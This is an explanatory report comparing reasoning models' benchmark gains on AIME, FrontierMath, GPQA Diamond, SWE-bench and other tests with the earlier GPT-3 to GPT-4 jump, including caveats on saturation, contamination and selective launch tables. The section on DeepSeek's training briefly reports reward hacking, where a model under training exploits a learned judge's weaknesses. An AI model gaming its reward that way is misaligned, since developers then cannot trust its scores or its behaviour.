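# How much reasoning models improve on hard technical benchmarks, and how the gains compare with earlier jumps in AI capability

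## Reasoning models and the tests they are measured on

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers a question. It learns to do this mainly through reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. OpenAI released the first such model, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek published a method for building one. By the end of 2025, most new large language models worked this way without special prompting, according to *Thinking Models Solve Bigger Problems*, a review of that year.

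When developers announced these models, they reported large gains on difficult tests in mathematics, science and programming. It is harder than the announcements suggest to judge whether these gains exceed earlier ones, such as the gain from GPT-3 to GPT-4, because few tests are both hard enough for the newest models and easy enough for the oldest. Scores also depend on much besides the model.

### How a model learns to work through a problem

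Developers build a language model in stages, beginning with pre-training. They feed the model a huge amount of text, split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and adjust its weights (its internal numbers) so that it gets better at predicting each token from the ones before. The model learns grammar, facts and a fair amount of mathematics and code from this training alone, because they all help it predict the next token. From 2019 to 2024, developers improved models mainly by doing more pre-training, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026).

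A model fresh from pre-training continues text and does not reliably answer questions, so developers train it further. For models such as GPT-4, this training relied on people to compare the model's answers and pick the ones they preferred. The newer method, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, replaces the human judge with an automatic check. It needs checkable tasks, whose answers a program can mark right or wrong, such as a sum with a known result or code that must pass tests.

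DeepSeek described the procedure in detail in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its engineers took a pre-trained model, gave it a question and had it produce 16 complete answers. A fixed rule marked each one. The training then compared every answer with the other 15 by computing its "advantage":

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

Here r is the answer's reward, and the mean and standard deviation are taken over all 16 rewards. Suppose that four answers are right and get a reward of 1, and twelve are wrong and get 0 (leaving aside a second reward for correct layout). The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then adjusts the weights slightly to make the tokens of the right answers more probable and those of the wrong answers less probable. DeepSeek repeated this for 10,400 steps of 32 questions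 each. If all 16 answers to a question are right, or all are wrong, the question contributes nothing because every reward equals the mean.

DeepSeek did not directly reward R1-Zero, the first version of R1, for good reasoning steps. Its reasoning still grew longer as training went on, and the model began to check its steps, abandon failed approaches and try others, though it had been given no examples of such behaviour to copy. Late in training, the engineers doubled the maximum answer length, and both answer length and accuracy jumped at that point. R1-Zero's reasoning was also hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek put the finished R1 through additional stages, including training on thousands of more readable examples.

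DeepSeek did not use a second neural network to judge answers to reasoning tasks because it had found that a model under heavy training learns to exploit such a judge's weaknesses, a problem known as reward hacking. Answers in mathematics and code can be checked in ways that are much harder to fool, which is a good reason to expect the largest gains there and to be careful about assuming similar gains in areas such as legal advice.

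OpenAI disclosed less about o1. Its *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) attributes the model's abilities to large-scale reinforcement learning on its chain of thought (its written working), but does not describe the training procedure in detail. Users saw only a summary of the chain of thought.

Writing out its working lets a language model do more computation before it answers. The model performs roughly the same amount of computation for each token it produces, so if it answers a hard problem at once, all the work must fit into the few passes through the network that produce the answer. If it first writes 5,000 tokens of working, it makes 5,000 more passes, and each can draw on the intermediate results already written. This is answer-time computing, as distinct from the computing used in training. OpenAI reported that o1's accuracy rose smoothly with both kinds. A model can also use answer-time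 computing to make many attempts at the same problem. Some of o1's launch results took the most common answer among 64 attempts, and others used a scoring program to rank 1,000 attempts, so a single-attempt result from one model is not comparable with a best-of-many result from another.

Getting models to work through a problem before answering predates o1. In 2022 researchers found that ordinary models did better when the question came with the words "let's think step by step". Training models to do this was new in 2024, and it coincided with other changes. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lists three changes that came within the same few months: more computing at answer time, heavier use of reinforcement learning after pre-training, and models that produce reasoning tokens. Epoch AI acknowledges that its own division into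 reasoning and non-reasoning models is not clean. Comparing o1 with GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model before it, therefore measures the combined effect of these changes, and separating their effects requires controlled experiments.

The label has since become looser because many models can now run with reasoning on or off. On one collection of tests, Google's Gemini 3 Flash used about 22 times as many tokens with reasoning on (160 million) as with it off (7.4 million). It is a stretch to call Gemini 3 Flash a "non-reasoning model" in the sense that GPT-4 was one, even with reasoning off.

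### The tests

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for marking them. The oldest in common use here is MATH, which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published in 2021. Its problems come from high-school competitions, and a program compares the model's final answer with the key. Epoch AI uses only the hardest problems, Level 5. OpenAI said in September 2024 that the best models already scored too high on MATH for it to distinguish between them, so it is now mainly useful for measuring past progress.

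The American Invitational Mathematics Examination, or AIME, took its place. The Mathematical Association of America sets it every year for strong high-school students trying to qualify for the national olympiad. Each paper has 15 questions, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so marking is easy and lucky guesses are rare. The two papers set each year have 30 questions in total. Each question is therefore worth more than three percentage points, so small differences between models on a single year's AIME mean very little.

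FrontierMath is much harder. Epoch AI runs it, and professional mathematicians write and vet the problems, which typically take a specialist several hours. Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and Tier 4 is research-level, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. The model may run Python code, and it submits a short program that must return the correct answer. Nobody checks the reasoning, so a model can solve even a Tier 4 problem without being able to prove its answer. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* discloses that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it. After finding errors in 42% of the problems, Epoch AI issued this second version in June 2026, with 295 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and 43 in Tier 4, so scores from before and after that date come from different tests.

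The usual science benchmark is GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 four-option multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that specialists wrote for David Rein and colleagues. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), a question qualified only if two other experts answered it correctly and most skilled non-experts got it wrong, even though they could search the web and spent over half an hour on average. Random guessing scores 25%. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* and Inspect Evals' *GPQA*, an entry in a British government library of tests, both quote an expert score of 65% alongside Diamond. That figure comes from the wider GPQA collection, which was not limited to questions that experts get right, so it probably understates how well experts do on Diamond.

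Humanity's Last Exam is broader, with 2,500 questions on subjects from mathematics to the humanities, some of them with images. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and the data company Scale AI assembled it with a large group of contributors. They explain in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) that the popular knowledge tests had become too easy for models. Each answer is marked right or wrong, and "I don't know" counts as wrong. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* notes that the organisers also keep a private set of questions, so that they can detect a model that has memorised the public ones.

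The coding tests resemble real work more closely. Each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified is a real bug report from one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the report and the unrepaired code, and must change the code to fix the bug. It never sees the tests used to grade its fix. Some of these tests fail until the bug is fixed, others check that nothing else has broken, and the fix must pass them all. In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers select the 500 tasks from an older, messier collection. It stopped reporting scores on them in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) attributes the decision to faulty tests and to solutions that had leaked into training data.

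Terminal-Bench gives a model a command line and a job to finish, such as compiling a program, configuring a system or training a small model. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) describes each task as having a written instruction, a sealed-off computing environment, a set of automatic tests and a reference solution. The organisers keep changing the collection. Version 2.0 had 89 tasks and version 3.0 had 74. For version 4.0 they removed eight tasks, repaired nineteen and allowed eight hours for each task. Their rules require every model to be retested when the first digit of the version number changes.

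Unlike the other benchmarks, ARC-AGI requires almost no knowledge. François Chollet, an AI researcher, introduced it in 2019, and the ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, now maintains it. Each puzzle in the first version shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must infer the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new case. The second version, released in March 2025, kept the format, but people take about 300 seconds to solve each puzzle instead of 30.

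The third version, which ARC Prize (2026) launched on 25 March 2026, consists of small games that come without instructions. The score measures how efficiently a model completes levels, rather than the share of games it wins. For each completed level, ARC Prize divides the number of moves in a good human performance by the number the model took, then squares the result, and caps it for models that use fewer moves than the human. A model that takes ten times as many moves as the human earns 1% for that level. Later levels count more than early ones.

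### What else a score depends on

A test is saturated when the best models score so near the maximum that its scores no longer distinguish them. Definitions differ in strictness. Deveci and Ataman (2025), in *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, count a benchmark as saturated once a model reaches 80%, and 27 of the 52 they examined were saturated by that definition. Terminal-Bench counts a single task as saturated only when every class of model in the latest generation solves it five times out of five. The 80% threshold seems too low for comparing generations, because models can still improve considerably between 80% and 99%. Deveci and Ataman's more important finding is that developers tend to stop reporting a test once their models do well on it, so the record ends where a long-term comparison would need it.

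Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. OpenAI compares it to showing students the exam in advance. Private question sets guard against it, as do new AIME papers for a while each year. But training on similar questions can also spoil a test. The ARC Prize Foundation believes that recent models have trained on large numbers of puzzles like its own. Its evidence includes a run in which Google's Gemini 3 used ARC's private numbering of colours in its working, although the prompt mentioned neither the numbering nor ARC.

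A harness is the software between the model and the test that sets the model's tools, its memory and how its context is managed. Terminal-Bench supplies a simple one, which *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) describes as a loop that sends keystrokes to a terminal session; a separate program marks the results. For its official ARC-AGI-3 results, the ARC Prize Foundation gives models only a five-sentence prompt and no harness. It had seen a specially built harness take one model from complete failure to near-complete success on one game but make no difference on another.

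Reasoning effort is the setting that controls how much computing a model uses when it answers. Artificial Analysis, a testing company, lists GPT-6 Astra separately at "Xhigh" and "Max", so a score for "GPT-6 Astra" without the setting is incomplete. Models with the same score can also use different amounts of computing. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1 on its high setting once tied on Artificial Analysis' combined index, but Claude Opus 4.5 used 48 million tokens and GPT-5.1 used 81 million.

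### The models

The main models compared here span six years. GPT-3, GPT-4 and GPT-4o are non-reasoning models, and the rest are reasoning models. ARC Prize published a result for o3 in December 2024, four months before OpenAI released the model, so the earliest o3 scores come from a system the public could not use. GPT-6 Astra reached users in stages from 3 September 2026 (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*). The tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* include the second version of FrontierMath Tier 4, ARC-AGI-3 and Terminal-Bench 4.0. All three date from 2026, and GPT-4 and o1-preview have no launch scores on any of them.

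| Model | Developer | Date |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 2020 |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 2023 |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | May 2024 |
| o1-preview | OpenAI | September 2024 |
| DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek | January 2025 |
| o3 | OpenAI | shown December 2024, released April 2025 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | April 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | September 2026 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | in use by November 2026 |
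| Gemini 4 (several models) | Google | autumn 2026 |

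## Scores at launch in mathematics, science and coding

When a company releases a model, it publishes a table comparing the model's benchmark scores with those of its predecessor and sometimes a few rivals. OpenAI's September 2024 table for o1 compares it with GPT-4o, a non-reasoning model released four months earlier. Most later tables compare one reasoning model with another. OpenAI released o3 and the non-reasoning GPT-4.1 within days of each other in April 2025, and its *Introducing GPT-5 for developers* (2025) gives scores for both, which allows a second direct comparison.

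In the tables below, "one attempt" means the average score when the model answers each question once. OpenAI did not state the number of attempts where none is listed.

### Mathematics

| Test | Older model | Newer model | Months between | Attempts and tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | GPT-4o, 9–12% | o1, 74% | 4 | one attempt, no tools |
| AIME 2024 | GPT-4o, 13% | o1, 83% | 4 | most common of 64 answers |
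| AIME 2025 | GPT-4.1, 46% | o3, 89% | 0 | no tools |
| AIME 2025 | o3, 89% | GPT-5, 95% | 4 | no tools |
| FrontierMath, first version | o3, 16% | GPT-5, 26% | 4 | Python |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, second version | GPT-5, 22% | GPT-6 Astra, 98% | 13 | Python |

The best-known result for o1 comes from the 2024 AIME. In OpenAI's announcement, GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on average, or 1.8 of the 15 on a paper, and o1 solved 74%, or 11.1. An appendix lists GPT-4o at 9.3% for one attempt, and OpenAI does not explain the difference. By either figure, o1 scored more than 60 points higher than a model released four months earlier. The public could not use this version of o1 in September, but got o1-preview, which solved 44.6%.

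With more attempts at each problem, o1 scored higher. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised its score to 83%, and ranking 1,000 answers with a trained scoring program raised it to 93%, or 13.9 problems out of 15. OpenAI used the 93% score to say that o1 would place among the top 500 students in the United States. Students submit only one set of answers, so o1's single-attempt score of 74% seems fairer to compare with human scores. Voting raised GPT-4o's score only from 9.3% to 13.4%, because it helps only on problems where the model's most common answer is right.

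The two kinds of score are easy to confuse. In OpenAI's bar charts, the solid part of a bar showed the score for one attempt and the shaded part showed the vote among 64, but readers commonly missed this, according to the Interconnects newsletter article *OpenAI's o3*. *Thinking Models Solve Bigger Problems* reports that o1-preview led GPT-4o by 43 points on this test, which is the gap between their voted scores. With one attempt each, the gap was 35 points.

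By April 2025, models without reasoning training had improved too. GPT-4.1 solved 46% of the 2025 AIME, about four times GPT-4o's share on the 2024 papers, though this comparison is loose because the papers differ. The reasoning model o3, released the same week as GPT-4.1, solved 89%. The gap was wider on the 2025 HMMT, a tournament organised by Harvard and MIT students, where GPT-4.1 scored 29% and o3 scored 82%. Four months later, GPT-5 scored 93% on the same test.

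When o3 and the smaller o4-mini launched, OpenAI (2025) reported that they scored 98.4% and 99.5% on the 2025 AIME papers when they could run Python code. It warned readers not to compare these with scores obtained without tools. The warning is sound because AIME answers are whole numbers below 1,000, which a short program can often find by trying the possibilities. According to the news site The Decoder, OpenAI described the 99.5% score as approaching saturation.

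By August 2025, some models scored so close to 100% on the AIME that the test no longer separated stronger models from weaker ones. That month OpenAI released two models that anyone could download, one with about 120 billion weights and one with about 20 billion. With tools, the smaller model scored 98.7% on AIME 2025 and the larger scored 97.9%. On GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, OpenAI found that the larger model scored almost nine points higher.

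FrontierMath stayed difficult for longer because its problems take specialists hours to solve. On the first version, GPT-5 solved 26% in August 2025, compared with 16% for o3. On the corrected version of Tier 4, the research-level part, Epoch AI lists GPT-5 at 22% and a Google model from June 2025 at zero. GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6% in September 2026, missing roughly one of the tier's forty or so problems.

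Astra's share of that climb was modest. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had already reached 83.0%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 had reached 87.8%, according to the comparison OpenAI published with Astra. OpenAI's private access to part of the benchmark probably does not explain most of the climb, since Fable reached its score without that access.

AI can now do harder mathematics than these tests require. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) lists major open problems that AI agents have solved, including the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. OpenAI published a smaller result obtained with Astra itself, a proof that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers differ by at most 186. The best earlier bound was 240.

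### Science

| Test | Older model | Newer model | Months between | Attempts and tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-4o, 51% | o1, 77% | 4 | one attempt, no tools |
| GPQA Diamond | o1, 77% | GPT-5, 86% | 11 | no tools |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5, 86% | GPT-6 Astra, 96% | 13 | best effort setting for Astra |
| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-4.1, 5% | o3, 20% | 0 | no tools |
| Humanity's Last Exam | o3, 20% | GPT-5, 25% | 4 | no tools |
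| Humanity's Last Exam | o3, 25% | GPT-6 Astra, 57% | 17 | with tools |
| Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol, 22% | GPT-6 Astra, 65% | under 9 | command line |

o1 gained 27 points over GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond, less than half its gain on the AIME, and the gain was very uneven across subjects. In physics, o1 rose from 59.5% to 92.8%. In chemistry it rose from 40.2% to 64.7%, and in biology only from 61.6% to 69.2%. A likely reason is that many physics questions can be worked out step by step from a few laws, while biology questions depend more on knowing the relevant facts. The biology figure deserves little weight on its own, though. The published percentages correspond to just 19 biology questions.

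OpenAI also had people with doctorates take GPQA Diamond, and o1 was the first model to outscore them. The company said this did not make o1 more capable than a PhD "in all respects". The additional training between o1-preview and o1 raised the single-attempt score by 30 points on the AIME but by only four on GPQA Diamond. When each model's answer was chosen by majority vote among 64 attempts, the two scored the same on GPQA Diamond.

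Later gains on GPQA Diamond came slowly, and by September 2026 there was little room for more. Astra scored 96.0%, GPT-5.6 Sol 94.6% and Claude Fable 5.1 93.7%. Gemini 3.8 Flash, from Google's cheaper range, scored 95.3%. Astra's lead over its predecessor is about three questions out of 198.

Scores on Humanity's Last Exam still differ widely between models. Without tools, GPT-4.1 answered 5.4% of the questions correctly, o3 20.2% and GPT-5 24.8%. With tools, Astra scored 57.2%, while o3 scored 24.9% at its launch, according to the technology news site Beebom. The tools include web search, and OpenAI acknowledged at o3's launch that a model with a browser can sometimes find the exact answer online. OpenAI blocked the sites where it had seen this happen, had another model check every attempt, and counted any that looked suspicious as wrong.

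Claude Fable 5.1 beat Astra on this test, scoring 65.0% in OpenAI's table. The table has no score for GPT-5.6 Sol, so it does not show how much Astra improved on Sol. Artificial Analysis ran the test itself and reports a gain of six points in *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

The largest gain in OpenAI's science results for Astra was on Terminal-Bench Science, where models carry out research workflows at a command line. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 22.4% of the tasks and Astra 64.6%. Anthropic's models made a similar gain at about the same time, from 21.4% for Fable 5 to 52.6% for Fable 5.1. Both companies may have begun to train heavily on this kind of work, but the scores don't show whether they did.

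A physics test from October 2026 is a useful check on all these figures because no model developer released it to launch a product. Chandra and colleagues, most of them academic physicists, collected 50 problems from specialists in theoretical physics. Each problem had to relate to current research and have an answer that was easy to check, hard to guess and not public. Many contributors modified a calculation from one of their recent papers. One problem adapts a published calculation about black holes from five dimensions to four. An author of the original paper needed about a day to make the change, and other experts would have needed several.

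The team turned every answer into numbers so that a program could mark it. Each agent, a model combined with a harness, had up to eight hours per problem (20 for one set of linked problems) and took the test twice, once with web search and once without.

| Model | Solved with web search | Solved without web search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 of 50 | 46 of 50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
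| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

Astra's run with web search cost about $116, or $2.33 per problem. It missed only one problem, which was to find an equation that would produce a given curve, and no other model solved that one either. Chandra and colleagues initially marked several more of Astra's answers wrong, but when they checked with the experts, they found that Astra's answers were right and the experts' solutions contained the errors.

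Most of the models did about as well without web access, even though many problems depend on formulas from specialist papers. Chandra and colleagues infer that the models have memorised much of the physics literature. Small differences in the table aren't reliable, because each agent ran only once in each condition. GLM 5.3 did better without the web mainly because it made an early sign error in the run with web access, which spoiled a set of linked problems. Some contributors had used AI to help solve their problems, so a few answers may have leaked.

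The test included no non-reasoning models, so it measures how well the best models do such calculations but not how much they have improved. The problems are also routine by research standards. Chandra and colleagues call them "turn-the-crank" problems and argue that a physicist's harder task is to choose what to calculate. In October 2026 they knew of no notable breakthrough in theoretical physics by an AI agent working alone. A month later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported that the new model had solved two open problems in the physics of black holes.

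### Coding

| Test | Older model | Newer model | Months between | Attempts and tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codeforces rating | GPT-4o, 808 | o1 (September 2024), 1,673 | 4 | 10 submissions per problem |
| Codeforces rating | o1 (as released), 1,891 | o3, 2,706 | 4 | not stated |
| SWE-bench Verified | GPT-4.1, 55% | o3, 69% | 0 | 477 of the 500 tasks |
| SWE-bench Verified | o3, 69% | GPT-5, 75% | 4 | 477 tasks, extra prompt for GPT-5 |
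| SWE-Bench Pro | GPT-5.1, about 51% | GPT-5.2, 56% | 1 | not stated |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | GPT-5.6 Sol, 37% | GPT-6 Astra, 58% | under 9 | command line |
| Coding Agent Index | GPT-5.6 Sol, 65 | GPT-6 Astra, 67 | under 9 | Codex harness |

Codeforces, a website for programming contests, rates contestants much as chess players are rated. In OpenAI's simulated contests, GPT-4o reached the 11th percentile of human competitors, o1-preview the 62nd and o1 the 89th. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI roles out o3, o4-Mini and Codex CLI* gives o1 a rating of 1,891 and o3 a rating of 2,706. That gap of 815 points is nearly as large as the 865 points between GPT-4o and the first o1. In chess, either gap would make the stronger player about 99% likely to win.

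As in mathematics, making many attempts can improve the result. OpenAI trained a version of o1 further on programming and entered it in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for school pupils. Under the same limits as the human contestants, ten hours in total and 50 submissions per problem, it scored 213 points, in the 49th percentile. If OpenAI had chosen the 50 submissions at random from the model's candidates, the score would have averaged 156. With 10,000 submissions per problem, the model scored 362, enough for a gold medal.

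Gains were smaller on SWE-bench Verified, where o3 led GPT-4.1 by 14.5 points in April 2025, compared with 42.5 points on AIME 2025. In August, GPT-5 scored six points higher than o3. *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* reports a score of 74.9% for GPT-5, just above the 74.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, but that lead is too small to be meaningful. OpenAI left out 23 of the 500 tasks because they did not run reliably on its computers. If those tasks counted as failures, GPT-5's score would be 71.5%.

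Developers then moved to SWE-Bench Pro, another test of software development. Fortune (2025) reported that GPT-5.2 scored 55.6% on it in December 2025, almost five points above GPT-5.1. By the time Astra came out, OpenAI was reporting scores on Terminal-Bench 4.0, where Astra scored 57.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 37.3%.

The same two models were much closer on other coding tests. On DeepSWE, Astra scored 74.1% and GPT-5.6 Sol 72.7%. On the Coding Agent Index, Artificial Analysis' combined score for models working inside coding harnesses, Astra got 67, two points more than its predecessor and three fewer than the leader, Claude Fable 5.1. Efficiency changed most on the index, with Astra needing only about a third as many tokens as GPT-5.6 Sol.

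The time between releases can also give a misleading rate of progress, because companies decide when to release models and the work behind two releases can overlap. OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model, after seven days. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026) reports that the new model gained 12 points on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and five on Humanity's Last Exam.

### Where the gains were large and where they were small

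o3 and GPT-4.1 make the best pair for comparing fields, since they share a developer and a release month. On AIME 2025, o3 made 79% fewer errors than GPT-4.1. It made half as many on GPQA Diamond and about a third fewer on SWE-bench Verified. On Humanity's Last Exam its score nearly quadrupled, but it still got four questions in five wrong. The advantage was greatest where a problem yields to a long derivation and the answer is easy to mark, which is what one would expect from the way developers train these models.

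On other tests, o3's advantage over GPT-4.1 shrank or disappeared. In a simulation of airline customer service, o3 scored 64.8% and GPT-4.1 scored 56.0%. On a test of picking out one of several near-identical requests in a very long text, o3 did slightly worse, at 55.0% against 57.2%. It did much worse on a test of open-ended factual questions without tools, where 23.5% of its claims were false, compared with 6.7% of GPT-4.1's. Mathematics scores alone would not have revealed this weakness in April 2025. GPT-5 reduced the rate of false claims to 2.8%, so reasoning training does not inevitably make a model less accurate.

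The o1 launch showed the same pattern on a smaller scale. Human judges who compared anonymous answers strongly preferred o1-preview to GPT-4o for mathematics, coding and data analysis, but not for some writing tasks. On MMLU, an older multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, GPT-4o had already scored 88.0%, which left little room for improvement, and o1 scored 90.8%.

### How long each test lasted

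| Test | Came into use | State by late 2026 | Useful life |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 2021 | too easy by September 2024 | about 3 years |
| GPQA Diamond | 2023 | leading models at 93–96% | nearly 3 years |
| SWE-bench Verified | 2024 | OpenAI stopped reporting it in February 2026 | about 18 months |
| AIME, as a launch test | September 2024 | 99.5% with Python in April 2025, 95% without in August 2025 | 7 to 11 months |
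| FrontierMath Tier 4, second version | June 2026 | 98% in September 2026 | 3 months |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2025 | 65% with tools in September 2026 | still in use |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 2026 | 58% in September 2026 | still in use |

The table's three-month figure for FrontierMath Tier 4 overstates how much faster models now master new tests. The second version repaired an existing set of problems, and models had already been improving on problems of this kind for a year. The climb from GPT-5's 22% to Astra's 98% took 13 months, which is longer than the AIME remained a challenge for models.

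SWE-bench Verified was dropped from the launch tables because of its flaws, so its retirement date does not show when models mastered it. The table does show that research-level mathematics with answers a program can check stayed hard for the best models for about a year after GPT-5, and that broad expert knowledge and long command-line tasks have stayed hard for longer.

### What a launch table cannot show

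Developers choose which test results to publish. OpenAI's results for Astra omit AIME, Codeforces and SWE-bench Verified, the three tests on which it had measured most of the progress from o1 to GPT-5. There are reasons to drop each of them, but without them readers cannot compare launch scores from GPT-4o to Astra on a single test of coding or competition mathematics. GPQA Diamond is the only test in the tables above that allows a comparison over that whole period. Other rows come from OpenAI's private tests, which outsiders cannot repeat. For example, Astra's success rate on "internal database migration tasks" rose from 42.7% to 63.9%.

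The developer also chooses the settings. OpenAI says that Astra's scores are the highest it found at any level of reasoning effort. Reporting the best of several runs favours lucky ones, and more effort does not always help. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6.1 Sol scored three points higher on the Coding Agent Index at its second-highest setting than at its highest. For SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI gave GPT-5 a short prompt telling it to check its solutions thoroughly, and says that the same prompt did not help o3. That may well be true, but the two scores still measure the models under different instructions.

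The launch announcements also include few comparisons with rival models. The o1 announcement compared the model mainly with OpenAI's own GPT-4o. In the Astra table, the only Google model is Gemini 3.8 Flash, and many of the cells for competing models are blank. The table omits Claude Fable 5.1's score on the Coding Agent Index, which Artificial Analysis put at 70 on the day of Astra's launch, the highest of any model. The omission may not have been deliberate, since Fable 5.1 was only days old and OpenAI did report that it scored higher than Astra on Humanity's Last Exam and on Artificial Analysis' overall index.

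Independent testing by Artificial Analysis found that Astra scored two to three points lower than GPT-5.6 Sol on several tests, including SciCode, a set of programming problems from the sciences. Astra also scored about 80 rating points lower on a test of professional work that Artificial Analysis had adapted from OpenAI's own data. OpenAI's launch table has no separate row for either test.

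## The jump to reasoning models beside the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4

Launch tables compare models released a few months apart. Judging whether reasoning models brought an unusually large jump requires an older jump for comparison, and the usual choice is the one from GPT-3 in 2020 to GPT-4 in 2023. After GPT-5 came out in August 2025, Epoch AI compared the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5 with the gain from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and found "dramatic improvements" in both.

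### Two jumps, two sets of tests

To capture progress as people in the field perceived it, Epoch AI looked for benchmarks that were widely cited between the two releases in each jump, especially ones the older model did poorly on. The tests for the later jump include GPQA Diamond, MATH Level 5 and a mock AIME. The best-known tests of the earlier period were MMLU, for general knowledge, and HumanEval, for programming.

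The table gives scores on several of these tests and on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real bugs. Most of the scores come from *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*, an article in the newsletter Obsolete about the reaction to GPT-5.

| Test | GPT-3 | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Gain to GPT-4 | Gain to GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 44% | 86% | 93% (o3) | 42 points | 7 points |
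| HumanEval | 0% | 67% | 93% | 67 points | 26 points |
| SWE-bench Verified | – | 3% (GPT-4 Turbo) | 65% | – | 62 points |
| GPQA Diamond | – | 25–51% (likely range) | 86% | – | 35–61 points |

The GPQA Diamond range is a rough bound based on the 25% expected from guessing and the 51% scored by GPT-4o, a later and presumably stronger model than GPT-4. GPT-5 scored 91% on the mock AIME.

GPT-4 made the bigger jump on the first two tests, and GPT-5's gain on the other two looks about as big as GPT-4's had been. The choice of tests largely explains this. When the older model scores badly on a test, most of the points are still available, so any much better model is likely to gain a lot of them. Epoch AI's method, which Epoch AI itself calls naive, can therefore show that both jumps were large, but it is a poor way to decide which was larger.

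It would be better to compare all three models on a single test, but *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports that most benchmarks saturate within years or even months of their introduction. By the time GPT-5 arrived, o3 had reached 93% on MMLU and o4-mini 99% on HumanEval. Older models often have no scores on newer tests. When Obsolete looked for GPT-4's scores on the eight main tests in a recent combined index, it found only one, from a later version of the model.

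Epoch AI had the same difficulty. It could not get scores for the original GPT-4 of March 2023 on three of its tests, so it used the earliest version available. For GPQA Diamond and MATH Level 5, this was a minor update from June 2023. For the mock AIME, it was GPT-4 Turbo from April 2024, a more substantial update. If the later versions were better, as Epoch AI assumes, the true gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is somewhat larger than the measured one.

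### The same jumps in task length

One measure, the time horizon, does cover all three models. It is the time human experts need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate, and it has no maximum. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, initially estimated the time horizon at 9 seconds for GPT-3, 5.4 minutes for GPT-4 and 138 minutes for GPT-5. Epoch AI calculates that it grew by a factor of 36 from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and by a factor of 25 from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

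Obsolete says these figures suggest a relative slowdown, though it notes that the first jump took 34 months and the second took 29. The slowdown disappears after adjusting for that difference. The horizon grew by a factor of 36 (5.2 doublings) in the first jump and 25 (4.6 doublings) in the second, so it doubled about every 6.6 months before GPT-4 and about every 6.2 months after it.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which uses 228 tasks instead of 170, lowers its estimate of GPT-4's time horizon to 3.5 minutes and raises GPT-5's to 214 minutes, 61 times as long. METR did not retest GPT-3, which would have needed significant changes to the software that connects models to their tasks' tools. If GPT-3's horizon were still the 9 seconds measured on the earlier set of tasks, GPT-4's gain over it would shrink to a factor of 23, and the later jump would be well over twice as large as the earlier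 one. If GPT-3's horizon had instead fallen by the same proportion as GPT-4's, the earlier factor would still be 36.

These ratios are imprecise. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) says the choice of tasks alone often leaves a horizon uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. If the errors in two such horizons are independent, their ratio is uncertain by a factor of about 2.7. With that much uncertainty, 25 and 36 are indistinguishable, and even the gap between 61 and 36 is weak evidence that the later jump was larger.

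### Why percentage points mislead

Epoch AI measured gains in percentage points but warned that equal gains are not always comparable, because going from 90% to 95% is arguably harder than going from 50% to 55%. The first halves a model's errors, while the second removes only a tenth of them.

Log-odds allow for this. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds:

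log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

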